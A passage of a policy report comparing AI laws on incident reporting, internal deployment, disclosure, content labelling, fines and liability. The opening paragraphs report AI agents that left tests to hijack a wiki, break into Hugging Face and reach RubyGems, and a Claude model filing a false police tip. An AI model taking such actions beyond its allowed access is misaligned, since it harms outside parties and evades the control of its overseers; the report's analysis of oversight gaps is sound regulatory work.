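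The wiki incident does not fit any of the code's four categories well. The agents did not disrupt critical infrastructure or injure anyone, and taking over an abandoned website is hard to describe as a serious breach. OpenAI eventually filed a report with the EU, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met Article 55's requirement to report "without undue delay". OpenAI filed no report on a May incident in which its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares says the Act required a report, though this depends on the same dispute about testing.

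Anthropic's October disclosures included smaller harms. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In July, one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune, the police system marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

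Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since 2025, so Anthropic could not easily argue that it was still unreleased. But a false tip that wastes little police time is not a serious incident under any of the definitions in the table. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. No regulator appears to have ordered this substantial correction.

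American law would have required few if any of these disclosures. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI has promised a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, but Johnston would prefer to expand the laws so that the public hears about incidents caused by any company.

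### Testing and internal use

Nearly all these harms came from tests or internal work, but the AI Act's duties typically begin when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. Lawyers have argued that this exclusion covers the summer's incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office has nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents.

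The Commission holds that the duties on the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The code takes the same approach and defines a model to include versions with few or no safeguards. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can act on a model before its release, because the Act is product legislation.

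The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the agent reached another organisation's servers. But the Act defines such tests as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to break into Hugging Face. The Commission has a better argument if the model, or a close variant, was already on sale, because the provider then owed the duties for that model anyway. Its case is much weaker for a model that the provider never released.

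*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines whether the rules cover a model that a company uses only inside its own organisation. A developer might use such a model to write code or run experiments, often with fewer safeguards and wider access than any customer gets. Customers, journalists and competitors never see it, so regulators lose most of their usual sources of information.

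Kwon and Casper find it plausible that the EU AI Act covers agents a company uses internally. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. Recital 97 adds that when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Most internal agents would qualify, because they combine a model with tools and other software. However, the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would probably rely on that exemption, though it is harder to call a process purely internal once it has damaged someone else's systems.

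California and New York explicitly require a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must review its assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally, and must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could use a model for its own research for months before deciding that its use was extensive. Illinois's law, passed after Kwon and Casper's paper, also covers the risk of a model evading oversight.

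The incident rules in these states therefore cover internal use but exclude most of the harms that occurred in 2026. The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm but may not apply to all testing and internal use. An unreleased model that breaks into a company's servers without injuring anyone could fall outside both sets of rules.

Monitoring has a similar gap, because the code defines post-market monitoring as starting when a company places a model on the market. Before that, signatories must run lighter evaluations at points they choose, and the detailed Model Report is due only around release. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model can also change constantly. If a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools, the model may be far more capable by March without any single change large enough to trigger a new assessment.

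A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying noncompliant models would not apply to models used only inside the company. Officials would also need to know which companies to ask. New York's register of large developers will help, but it will not show which models they run internally.

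## What must companies disclose, and to whom?

Companies report incidents to an authority after something has gone wrong, but they also have routine duties to disclose information to several groups. A songwriter may want to know whether a developer trained a model on particular lyrics. A regulator wants test results, a firm building on the model wants to know where it fails, and someone watching a video of a politician wants to know whether it is real.

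| Audience | EU AI Act | SB 53 and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public and researchers | Training-data summary; signatories of the Code of Practice also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, if necessary to manage systemic risk | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Intended users and uses of a service |
| Regulators | Technical documentation on request; signatories also send full frameworks and Model Reports | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Filing before launch; explanation of training data and algorithms on request |
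| Business customers | Capabilities and limits of the model | No separate duty | No separate duty in the labelling rules |
| People who meet the output | Chatbot notices, machine-readable marks, deepfake labels | None; California deals with labels in a separate law | Visible labels and metadata |

China's labelling rules cover only the last row. The other Chinese duties come from its 2023 rules on generative AI.

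### Safety frameworks and model reports

Under SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, every frontier developer's transparency report must include a website, a means of contact, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. This requirement is undemanding, since most product pages already contain this information. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, which is more useful, and they can do so in the system card they usually publish with a new model. New York will require identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

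Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 gives nobody an express right to demand that text. California's attorney general would have to use general investigative powers or sue to obtain it, and would first need reason to suspect that the redacted part mattered.

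As first passed, New York's law went further, giving the state's attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol on request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that in the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law and receives the reports instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists grounds for redaction and a five-year rule that match California's. It is less clear whether the new office can demand the unredacted protocol.

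The EU's disclosure rules are better for regulators but worse for the public. The AI Act doesn't require providers to publish a safety framework, and signatories of the Code of Practice need only publish summaries. But signatories give the AI Office the full documents, without redactions unless national security law requires them.

Even readers with the complete published text may struggle to see what has changed since the last version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive safety frameworks with the developers' accounts of each revision. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. For 30% of these, the account did not mention even the general type of commitment affected. For another 34%, it mentioned the type but not what had happened to it. For example, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example ("e.g. 2x") from a threshold for AI research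 while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them, and developers were less likely to identify weakenings than strengthenings. Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the 30% figure is the more reliable one. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

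SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the Code of Practice requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Developers can satisfy either requirement in general terms. Zhu wants them to list every material change and its direction. Readers can compare the versions themselves if both are public, but Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, leaving only the company's own description of what changed.

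### Training-data summaries

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using the Commission's template. The provider describes itself, the model and the broad types of data, then lists its sources, including public datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. It also explains how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

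For scraped data, the template requires a large provider to name only the top 10% of web domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. The songwriter might therefore learn that the provider scraped a lyrics site, but not whether it used a particular song. The AI Office can demand further information from the provider, but the songwriter cannot.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four documents clearly meant as summaries, all from smaller developers or public projects, and a similar one for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They scored all five on up to 242 points of clarity, completeness and usefulness. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, got an A for transparency,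 and Phi-4 got a D. The Phi-4 document's answer to a question about whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, but the duty already applied to newer models when the search took place, and many of the large providers had released some. The results show that most of them did little to comply before the AI Office could fine them. They may have done more since enforcement began in August 2026.

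### What regulators receive

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation that covers the model's design, training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" before it uses its formal powers. China's regulators can require a provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data and how its algorithms work.

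California's confidential channel is weaker. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but not these summaries. The summaries are also not on the law's list of documents that the office may pass to the legislature, the governor and other agencies.

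*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check its reports. It argues that the incentive to mislead is still weak, because the reports and the published framework create a written record that officials can use later. This argument is reasonable for outright lies but weaker for omissions, since officials may never learn what a summary left out.

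Regulators sometimes learn of an incident from a public disclosure before they receive any confidential report. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the July break-in at Hugging Face from "a company blog post" (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### What business customers receive

A firm that builds a hospital triage tool on someone else's model needs to know what the model does badly. The AI Act requires the model's provider to give the firm enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet its own legal duties. Providers that have signed the Code of Practice should normally answer requests for more information within 14 days. The provider can still protect its trade secrets, and the firm has no right to see everything the AI Office can see. If the provider withholds too much, the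 firm can complain through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The hospital will gain its own rights in December 2027, when providers of high-risk systems must start giving deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how staff should oversee the system. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent requirement, although customers can read the public transparency report and negotiate for more information in a contract.

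### Notices and labels in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, covers disclosure to people who use a chatbot or see its output. If a political campaign buys a chatbot to answer voters' questions and an AI tool to make videos, the article divides the disclosure duties between the companies that supply the tools and the campaign that uses them.

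1. Chatbot notice. The chatbot's provider must design it so that voters learn they are dealing with AI at the start of the first interaction. It can skip the notice only if the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.
2. Machine-readable mark. The video tool's provider must mark every output, for example with metadata or an invisible watermark, so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. The mark must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible.
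3. Deepfake label. If the campaign makes a realistic video of its opponent, the campaign must disclose that the video is artificial. Viewers must be able to see or hear the label without special tools by the time they first encounter the video, so the hidden mark is not enough.
4. Text label. If the campaign publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest, it must label that too. It doesn't have to if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check does not count as a review.

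Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric features must also tell the people exposed to it.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers need not mark source code, output that only machines will process, or the results of standard editing. An obviously satirical or artistic work still needs a disclosure, but it should not spoil the work. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines also extend the chatbot rule to AI agents, which should disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting.

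These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but there was no extra time for notices or visible labels. Nobody has to label content made before August.

The largest gap concerns private individuals. Someone who makes and posts a deepfake of a politician for fun is not a deployer under the Act, so they have no duty to label it. The provider's hidden mark may be the only sign that the video is artificial, and it helps only if it survives copying and someone checks for it.

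Companies can use a voluntary code, the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content, to show that they comply with the rules on marks and labels. More than 180 organisations had signed it by 31 July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Signatories can rely on the code when a regulator questions them, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate and may face more requests for information. OpenAI was among the first to sign. Gao reported that in August it was using both attached credentials and an invisible watermark, had recently extended them to audio, and planned to cover text once standards matured. Text is hard to mark because it has no pixels in which to hide a signal, and people can easily paraphrase it.

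### China's labelling rules

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. Providers must add visible or audible labels to content such as chatbot text, synthetic voices and generated faces. They must also embed metadata in the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and includes the provider's name or code.

China also gives duties to platforms. A platform must check uploaded files for the metadata and add a notice for viewers. If it finds no metadata but detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, so the private individual with the deepfake would have to declare it in China. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

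In China, a user can ask a provider for a file without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, and must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. This helps film-makers and designers, but it also lets the authorities trace unlabelled content to a person. China's system covers more of the steps between maker and viewer than the EU's does, but it reduces anonymity in a way that many democracies would find hard to accept.

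### How much companies disclose in practice

The longest-running measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. For the most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators covering how a company built its model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven of the 13 reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six.

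The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, and how people use their models and with what effects. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. SB 53 does not require companies to disclose a model's size or architecture.

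The 17-point fall overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter. They also added four companies that mostly scored badly. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

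*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives a better impression. It scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the AI Act's documentation criteria, and they averaged 26.9 points out of 42. The top ten all have downloadable weights, and Apertus came first again, with 38. Its score shows that a developer can meet these requirements if it plans for them, though Apertus, as a public project, has fewer commercial secrets to protect.

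The index came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a test of those laws. There seems to be no systematic study yet of the model reports published under SB 53.

### Does disclosure change conduct?

Supporters of disclosure hope it will improve companies' conduct as well as inform people. A company that has to publish its test results may test more carefully and fix embarrassing faults first. This works only if a reader can judge the document and can either penalize the company or persuade someone else who can.

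Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, doubt that current rules on training data meet these conditions. Advocates often compare such rules to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues point out that American food labels have a poor record. In a random sample from 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The Food and Drug Administration later stopped random checks and won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Shoppers could punish a company by buying something else, but they couldn't test the vitamin content at home.

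Copyright owners are in a similar position. They can impose very large costs (Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion), but a list of domains doesn't show whether a developer used a particular work. Shen and colleagues think owners would need a way to ask whether a given work was in the training data, and they find no current policy that requires this. The threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to disclose as little as possible. California's separate training-data law, AB 2013, names no agency to enforce it, and the state's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. A developer might sensibly risk that penalty to avoid giving evidence to a copyright owner.

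Researchers can judge a safety framework but have little power over the company. Publicity sometimes gets companies to disclose more. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each after the index's researchers asked for reports. They did not necessarily change how they built or tested their models, and many declined to take part the following year without any obvious penalty.

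In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential risk summaries, but only the attorney general can sue, and SB 53 does not provide for the attorney general to see the summaries. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and impose fines, so the EU's disclosure duties are more likely to change companies' conduct, if the office has enough staff to read what it receives.

Business customers may have the most influence, because they often employ people who can test a model and they can take their money elsewhere. In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on how they built their models, which is consistent with this. With only thirteen companies, there could be other explanations.

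Preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. This is also some direct evidence that a capable reader can change what a company does. But METR was a specialist with unusual access, so we can infer little from this case about documents that a company posts for the general public.

Labels on AI content can be useful even if they don't change how companies behave, because a viewer who sees one can discount the video immediately. But most viewers can't tell when a label is missing, and once they are used to seeing labels, they may trust unlabelled fakes more. Platforms and journalists can check for machine-readable marks, but a video without one may still be fake, because its maker could have removed the mark or used a tool that never added one.

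## What can happen to a company that breaks a rule?

A company that breaks an AI law may have to pay a fine, change or withdraw a product, or compensate the people it has harmed. The maximum fine varies widely. It is about $20,000 under South Korea's AI Basic Act and 7% of a company's worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act. The table is current as of 5 December 2026.

| Framework | Maximum fine | Who imposes it | Orders or market withdrawal | Can individuals sue under it? |
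|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Yes | No, but they can complain to an authority |
| EU AI Act: most other duties on AI systems | €15 million or 3% | Same | Yes | Same |
| EU AI Act: misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | Same | Yes | Same |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | European Commission | Yes | No |
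| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | None in the act | Only employees, over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | Ban on operating without a disclosure statement | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; main duties from 2028) | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | Ban on operating without a disclosure statement | No |
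| China's generative AI rules | None of their own; up to 10 million yuan under the cybersecurity law, or 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under the privacy law | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Yes, including suspension of the service | Not under these rules, but under privacy and tort law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won | Science ministry | Orders to stop or correct a breach | No |
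| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None | Nobody | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | None | Nobody | Only through national law | Only through national law |
| US Senate bill of September 2026 (not law) | $250,000 per violation per day | Federal government | Unclear | Unclear |

The maximum EU fine for a large company is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of its turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, extended this lower maximum to slightly larger firms, except for prohibited practices. The article on general-purpose models has no lower maximum for smaller firms, so a model provider with a turnover of only €100 million could face a fine of €15 million.

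The American state laws punish much the same failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, not reporting an incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. Illinois also punishes not having an audit. The penalty clauses, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, apply only to large frontier developers. An attorney general would need another law to act against smaller frontier developers that neglect their lighter duties.

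New York's original penalties were ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The superseded text in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an order. The new penalty clause does not mention orders, though the attorney general may be able to seek one under the state's general laws.

New York and Illinois also ban large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty for violating this ban is small. In Illinois it is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives the same figure for New York. A company that ignored the requirement for a year would owe $365,000.

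China's rules on generative AI set no fines of their own. They direct officials to penalties in other laws, and where those laws don't provide one, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. The privacy law also lets officials fine the managers responsible and ban them from senior posts. For a chatbot company, suspension is probably a bigger threat than the fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) allowed under the cybersecurity law.

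South Korea's AI act allows fines for only three things: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative when one is required, and defying an order to stop or correct a breach. A developer that never set up the required safety monitoring would therefore risk a fine only if it also defied an order to do so. The government has promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

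The United States has no comparable federal penalties, but several bills would create them. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one that would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reported two weeks later that the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. Another bill from Warner would set a penalty of at least $100,000 for each day a noncompliant model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A House draft would instead override state laws on AI development for three years.

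### The AI Office's powers over models

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had four formal powers over providers of general-purpose models. They increase in severity, but the office does not have to use every one before imposing a fine.

1. Request for information (Article 91). The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fine for a false or incomplete answer. The European Commission's text of the article makes the company responsible for the answer even if its lawyers supply it.
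2. Evaluation (Article 92). The office can use this power to investigate a systemic risk as well as to follow up inadequate documents. It must first consult the board on which the member states sit.
3. Corrective measures, restriction or withdrawal (Article 93). The Act's word for these orders is "request", which makes them sound optional, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.
4. Fine (Article 101). The Commission must first let the provider respond to preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

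Before each of the first three steps, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments at the third step, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their conduct. Christoph gives the maximum fine for ignoring an information request or refusing access as 1% of turnover, but the European Commission's text of Article 101 sets it at 3%, the same as for any other breach, so a provider can't lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence.

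*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out these powers in much more detail. Officials can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off any logs of what they do, which would stop it from seeing which tests they ran. If the European Commission appoints outside experts, it must check for any contracts they have had with providers in at least the previous 12 months.

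The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely at first sight. So although the AI Act does not make providers wait for approval, the Commission might be able to stop a dangerous launch if it learned of the danger in time.

A provider could challenge this power by arguing that the Act lets the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, but that a power to block a launch is too important to create through such rules. The grounds for a fine in Article 101 also do not mention interim measures, so it is unclear what the Commission could do to a provider that ignored one, apart from fining it for the underlying breach.

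### Time limits and access to the file

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine on a model provider. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes an investigative step, such as requesting information or inviting the provider to a dialogue, but it cannot exceed ten years in total.

Suppose a provider's breach ends on 1 March 2027. The Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032 to impose a fine. If it sends an information request on 1 February 2030, the deadline moves to 1 February 2035, and further steps could extend it to 1 March 2037 at the latest. The countdown pauses during any court case over the decision. Because a model can become obsolete within a year, a provider could still face a fine long after its model is obsolete.

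A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the provider names can read the full file, and they can't show it to their client. This protects competitors and customers that have given evidence, but it could also prevent the company's own engineers from explaining why a piece of evidence is wrong. The advisers have one week to ask for a version they can share.

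On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules that would apply much the same approach to AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six investigative steps would restart the five-year period, again with a ten-year maximum, and that companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

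### Stronger powers over AI systems

The AI Office directly supervises two groups of AI systems: those whose provider also made the underlying model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT should fall into the first group, since OpenAI makes both the product and its models. Exceptions include AI in critical infrastructure and in products covered by EU safety law.

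The office has more powers over the providers of these systems than over model providers. Under the amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, its staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms, with police help if necessary. If they find a breach, they can charge the company for the investigation. The office must also publish its decisions, including the company's name and any penalty.

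It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day, or €500 million over a year.

Article 101 mentions such periodic payments when it explains how to set their size, but it does not give the Commission the power to impose them on model providers. The articles on models also do not provide for searches of company premises. A company that breaks the rule on labelling chatbots could therefore face more pressure to cooperate than one that refuses to assess whether its model could help make a biological weapon. The Commission can partly make up for this by using its wide rights of access to the model.

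### When does a fine deter?

A fine is large enough to deter a company if the expected fine is greater than what the company gains from the breach. If the breach is worth G, the fine is F, and the probability of being fined is p, then the expected fine is p × F, which exceeds the gain only if p is greater than G/F.

A hypothetical firm with a turnover of $50 billion would gain $100 million by launching a model on schedule instead of delaying it to finish a required evaluation. The table compares that gain with the maximum fine under each rule, though not all of these rules would cover a skipped evaluation.

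| Rule | Maximum fine for this firm | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| EU prohibited practices, 7% | $3.5 billion | 2.9% |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, 3% | $1.5 billion | 6.7% |
| EU rule on misleading information, 1% | $500 million | 20% |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | Never deters |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Never deters |

Under the EU's model rules, the firm should comply if it thinks the chance of the maximum fine is above 6.7%. Under SB 53, breaking the rule would leave it $99 million better off even if it were certain to be fined, so better detection wouldn't deter it.

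The European result assumes that the firm pays the maximum fine immediately. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so it may fine a company much less. A fine of $150 million, a tenth of the ceiling, would deter the firm only if the chance of being fined were at least 67%. If the firm instead expects to pay the full $1.5 billion after five years, and discounts future costs at 10% a year, the fine is worth about $930 million today and the threshold rises to 10.7%. The firm also has to estimate how likely a fine is, and its estimate will depend on how readily the authorities have used their powers so far.

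The formula leaves out four other things.

**Repeated violations.** Maximum fines for 100 violations would cancel a $100 million gain in California. In New York or Illinois, where the maximum rises after the first violation, 34 would be enough. The penalty clauses don't explain how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether ten missing test results are one violation or ten. The daily fine in the Schatz–Warner bill would take 400 days to reach $100 million for a single violation. If the EU's daily penalty for AI systems applied, this firm would owe up to $6.8 million a day and could lose the gain by day 15.

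Besides fining a firm, the European Commission can order it to keep a model off the market. If the order lasted until the firm finished the evaluation, the firm would gain nothing in Europe by skipping it. SB 53 gives California no equivalent power, so the formula understates the EU's deterrent more than California's.

**Reputation.** A company found to have lied about a dangerous model could lose customers, investors and staff. These losses are hard to estimate, but they are the best reason to think a $1 million penalty might still influence a very large company.

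**Legal costs.** An investigation takes up lawyers' and engineers' time even if it ends without a fine. For a firm of this size, these costs could easily exceed the $1 million, though they would be small next to a gain of $100 million.

### Laws without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act relies on cooperation instead of penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, then give the companies guidance and advice. A company that ignores the advice faces no penalty for doing so, but it may attract bad publicity and encourage legislators to write a stricter law.

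Japan's other laws still apply, so a company that misuses personal data or infringes copyright can face the usual penalties and lawsuits, whether or not it used AI. But existing laws don't cover every risk. For example, if a developer released a model without testing whether it could help with a cyberattack, officials could advise the developer to run the test but could not use the act to require it.

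The Council of Europe convention has no court of its own and no fines. It would affect a company only if the company's national government passed a law, or enforced an existing one, to meet its duties under the convention. A country that joins must provide remedies for people whose human rights AI has violated, set up effective oversight, and report to a conference of the other members on what it has done. For private companies, it can either apply the convention's rules directly or take other suitable measures.

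### Can an injured person sue?

New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for breaches of their frontier AI acts, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Someone injured by an AI product can still sue for negligence or under product liability law, and some cases rely on what a company promised its customers.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but complaining does not entitle the person to any money. Since 27 July 2026, approved consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions over breaches that harm consumers.

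Compensation for injuries will often depend on the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, which the 1985 directive left unclear. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not careless.

Suppose a hospital's AI triage tool sends home a patient who is having a heart attack, and the patient suffers lasting damage. The patient must show that the tool was defective, that they were injured, and that the defect caused the injury, but not which mistake the developer made. They can sue the firm that made the tool. If the defect was in the underlying model, they can also sue the AI lab that supplied it, because the directive covers makers of components.

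The patient would still struggle to prove a defect inside a neural network, so the directive helps in two main ways. If the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, and if the firm refuses, the court presumes the tool was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The firm can try to rebut either presumption. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, breaking them could help an injured person win compensation as well as expose the firm to a fine.

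If the firm controlled a later update, it can't escape liability by showing that the update introduced the defect. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence could become important for AI developers, who often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defects at €70 million or more, and the new one removes that option. If the triage tool injured 1,000 patients and each won €100,000, the firm would owe €100 million. Because damages grow with the number of people harmed, they can deter a company when a fixed fine would not. But a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak reason to spend more on preventing a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times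 over.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. If CV-sorting software rejected a job applicant because of their age, the applicant would have to bring a claim under discrimination law, usually against the employer rather than the software's maker.

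The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims like these. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. People with claims outside the Product Liability Directive now depend on national law, and how much help they get in proving their case varies by country.

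## How have the binding rules been enforced so far?

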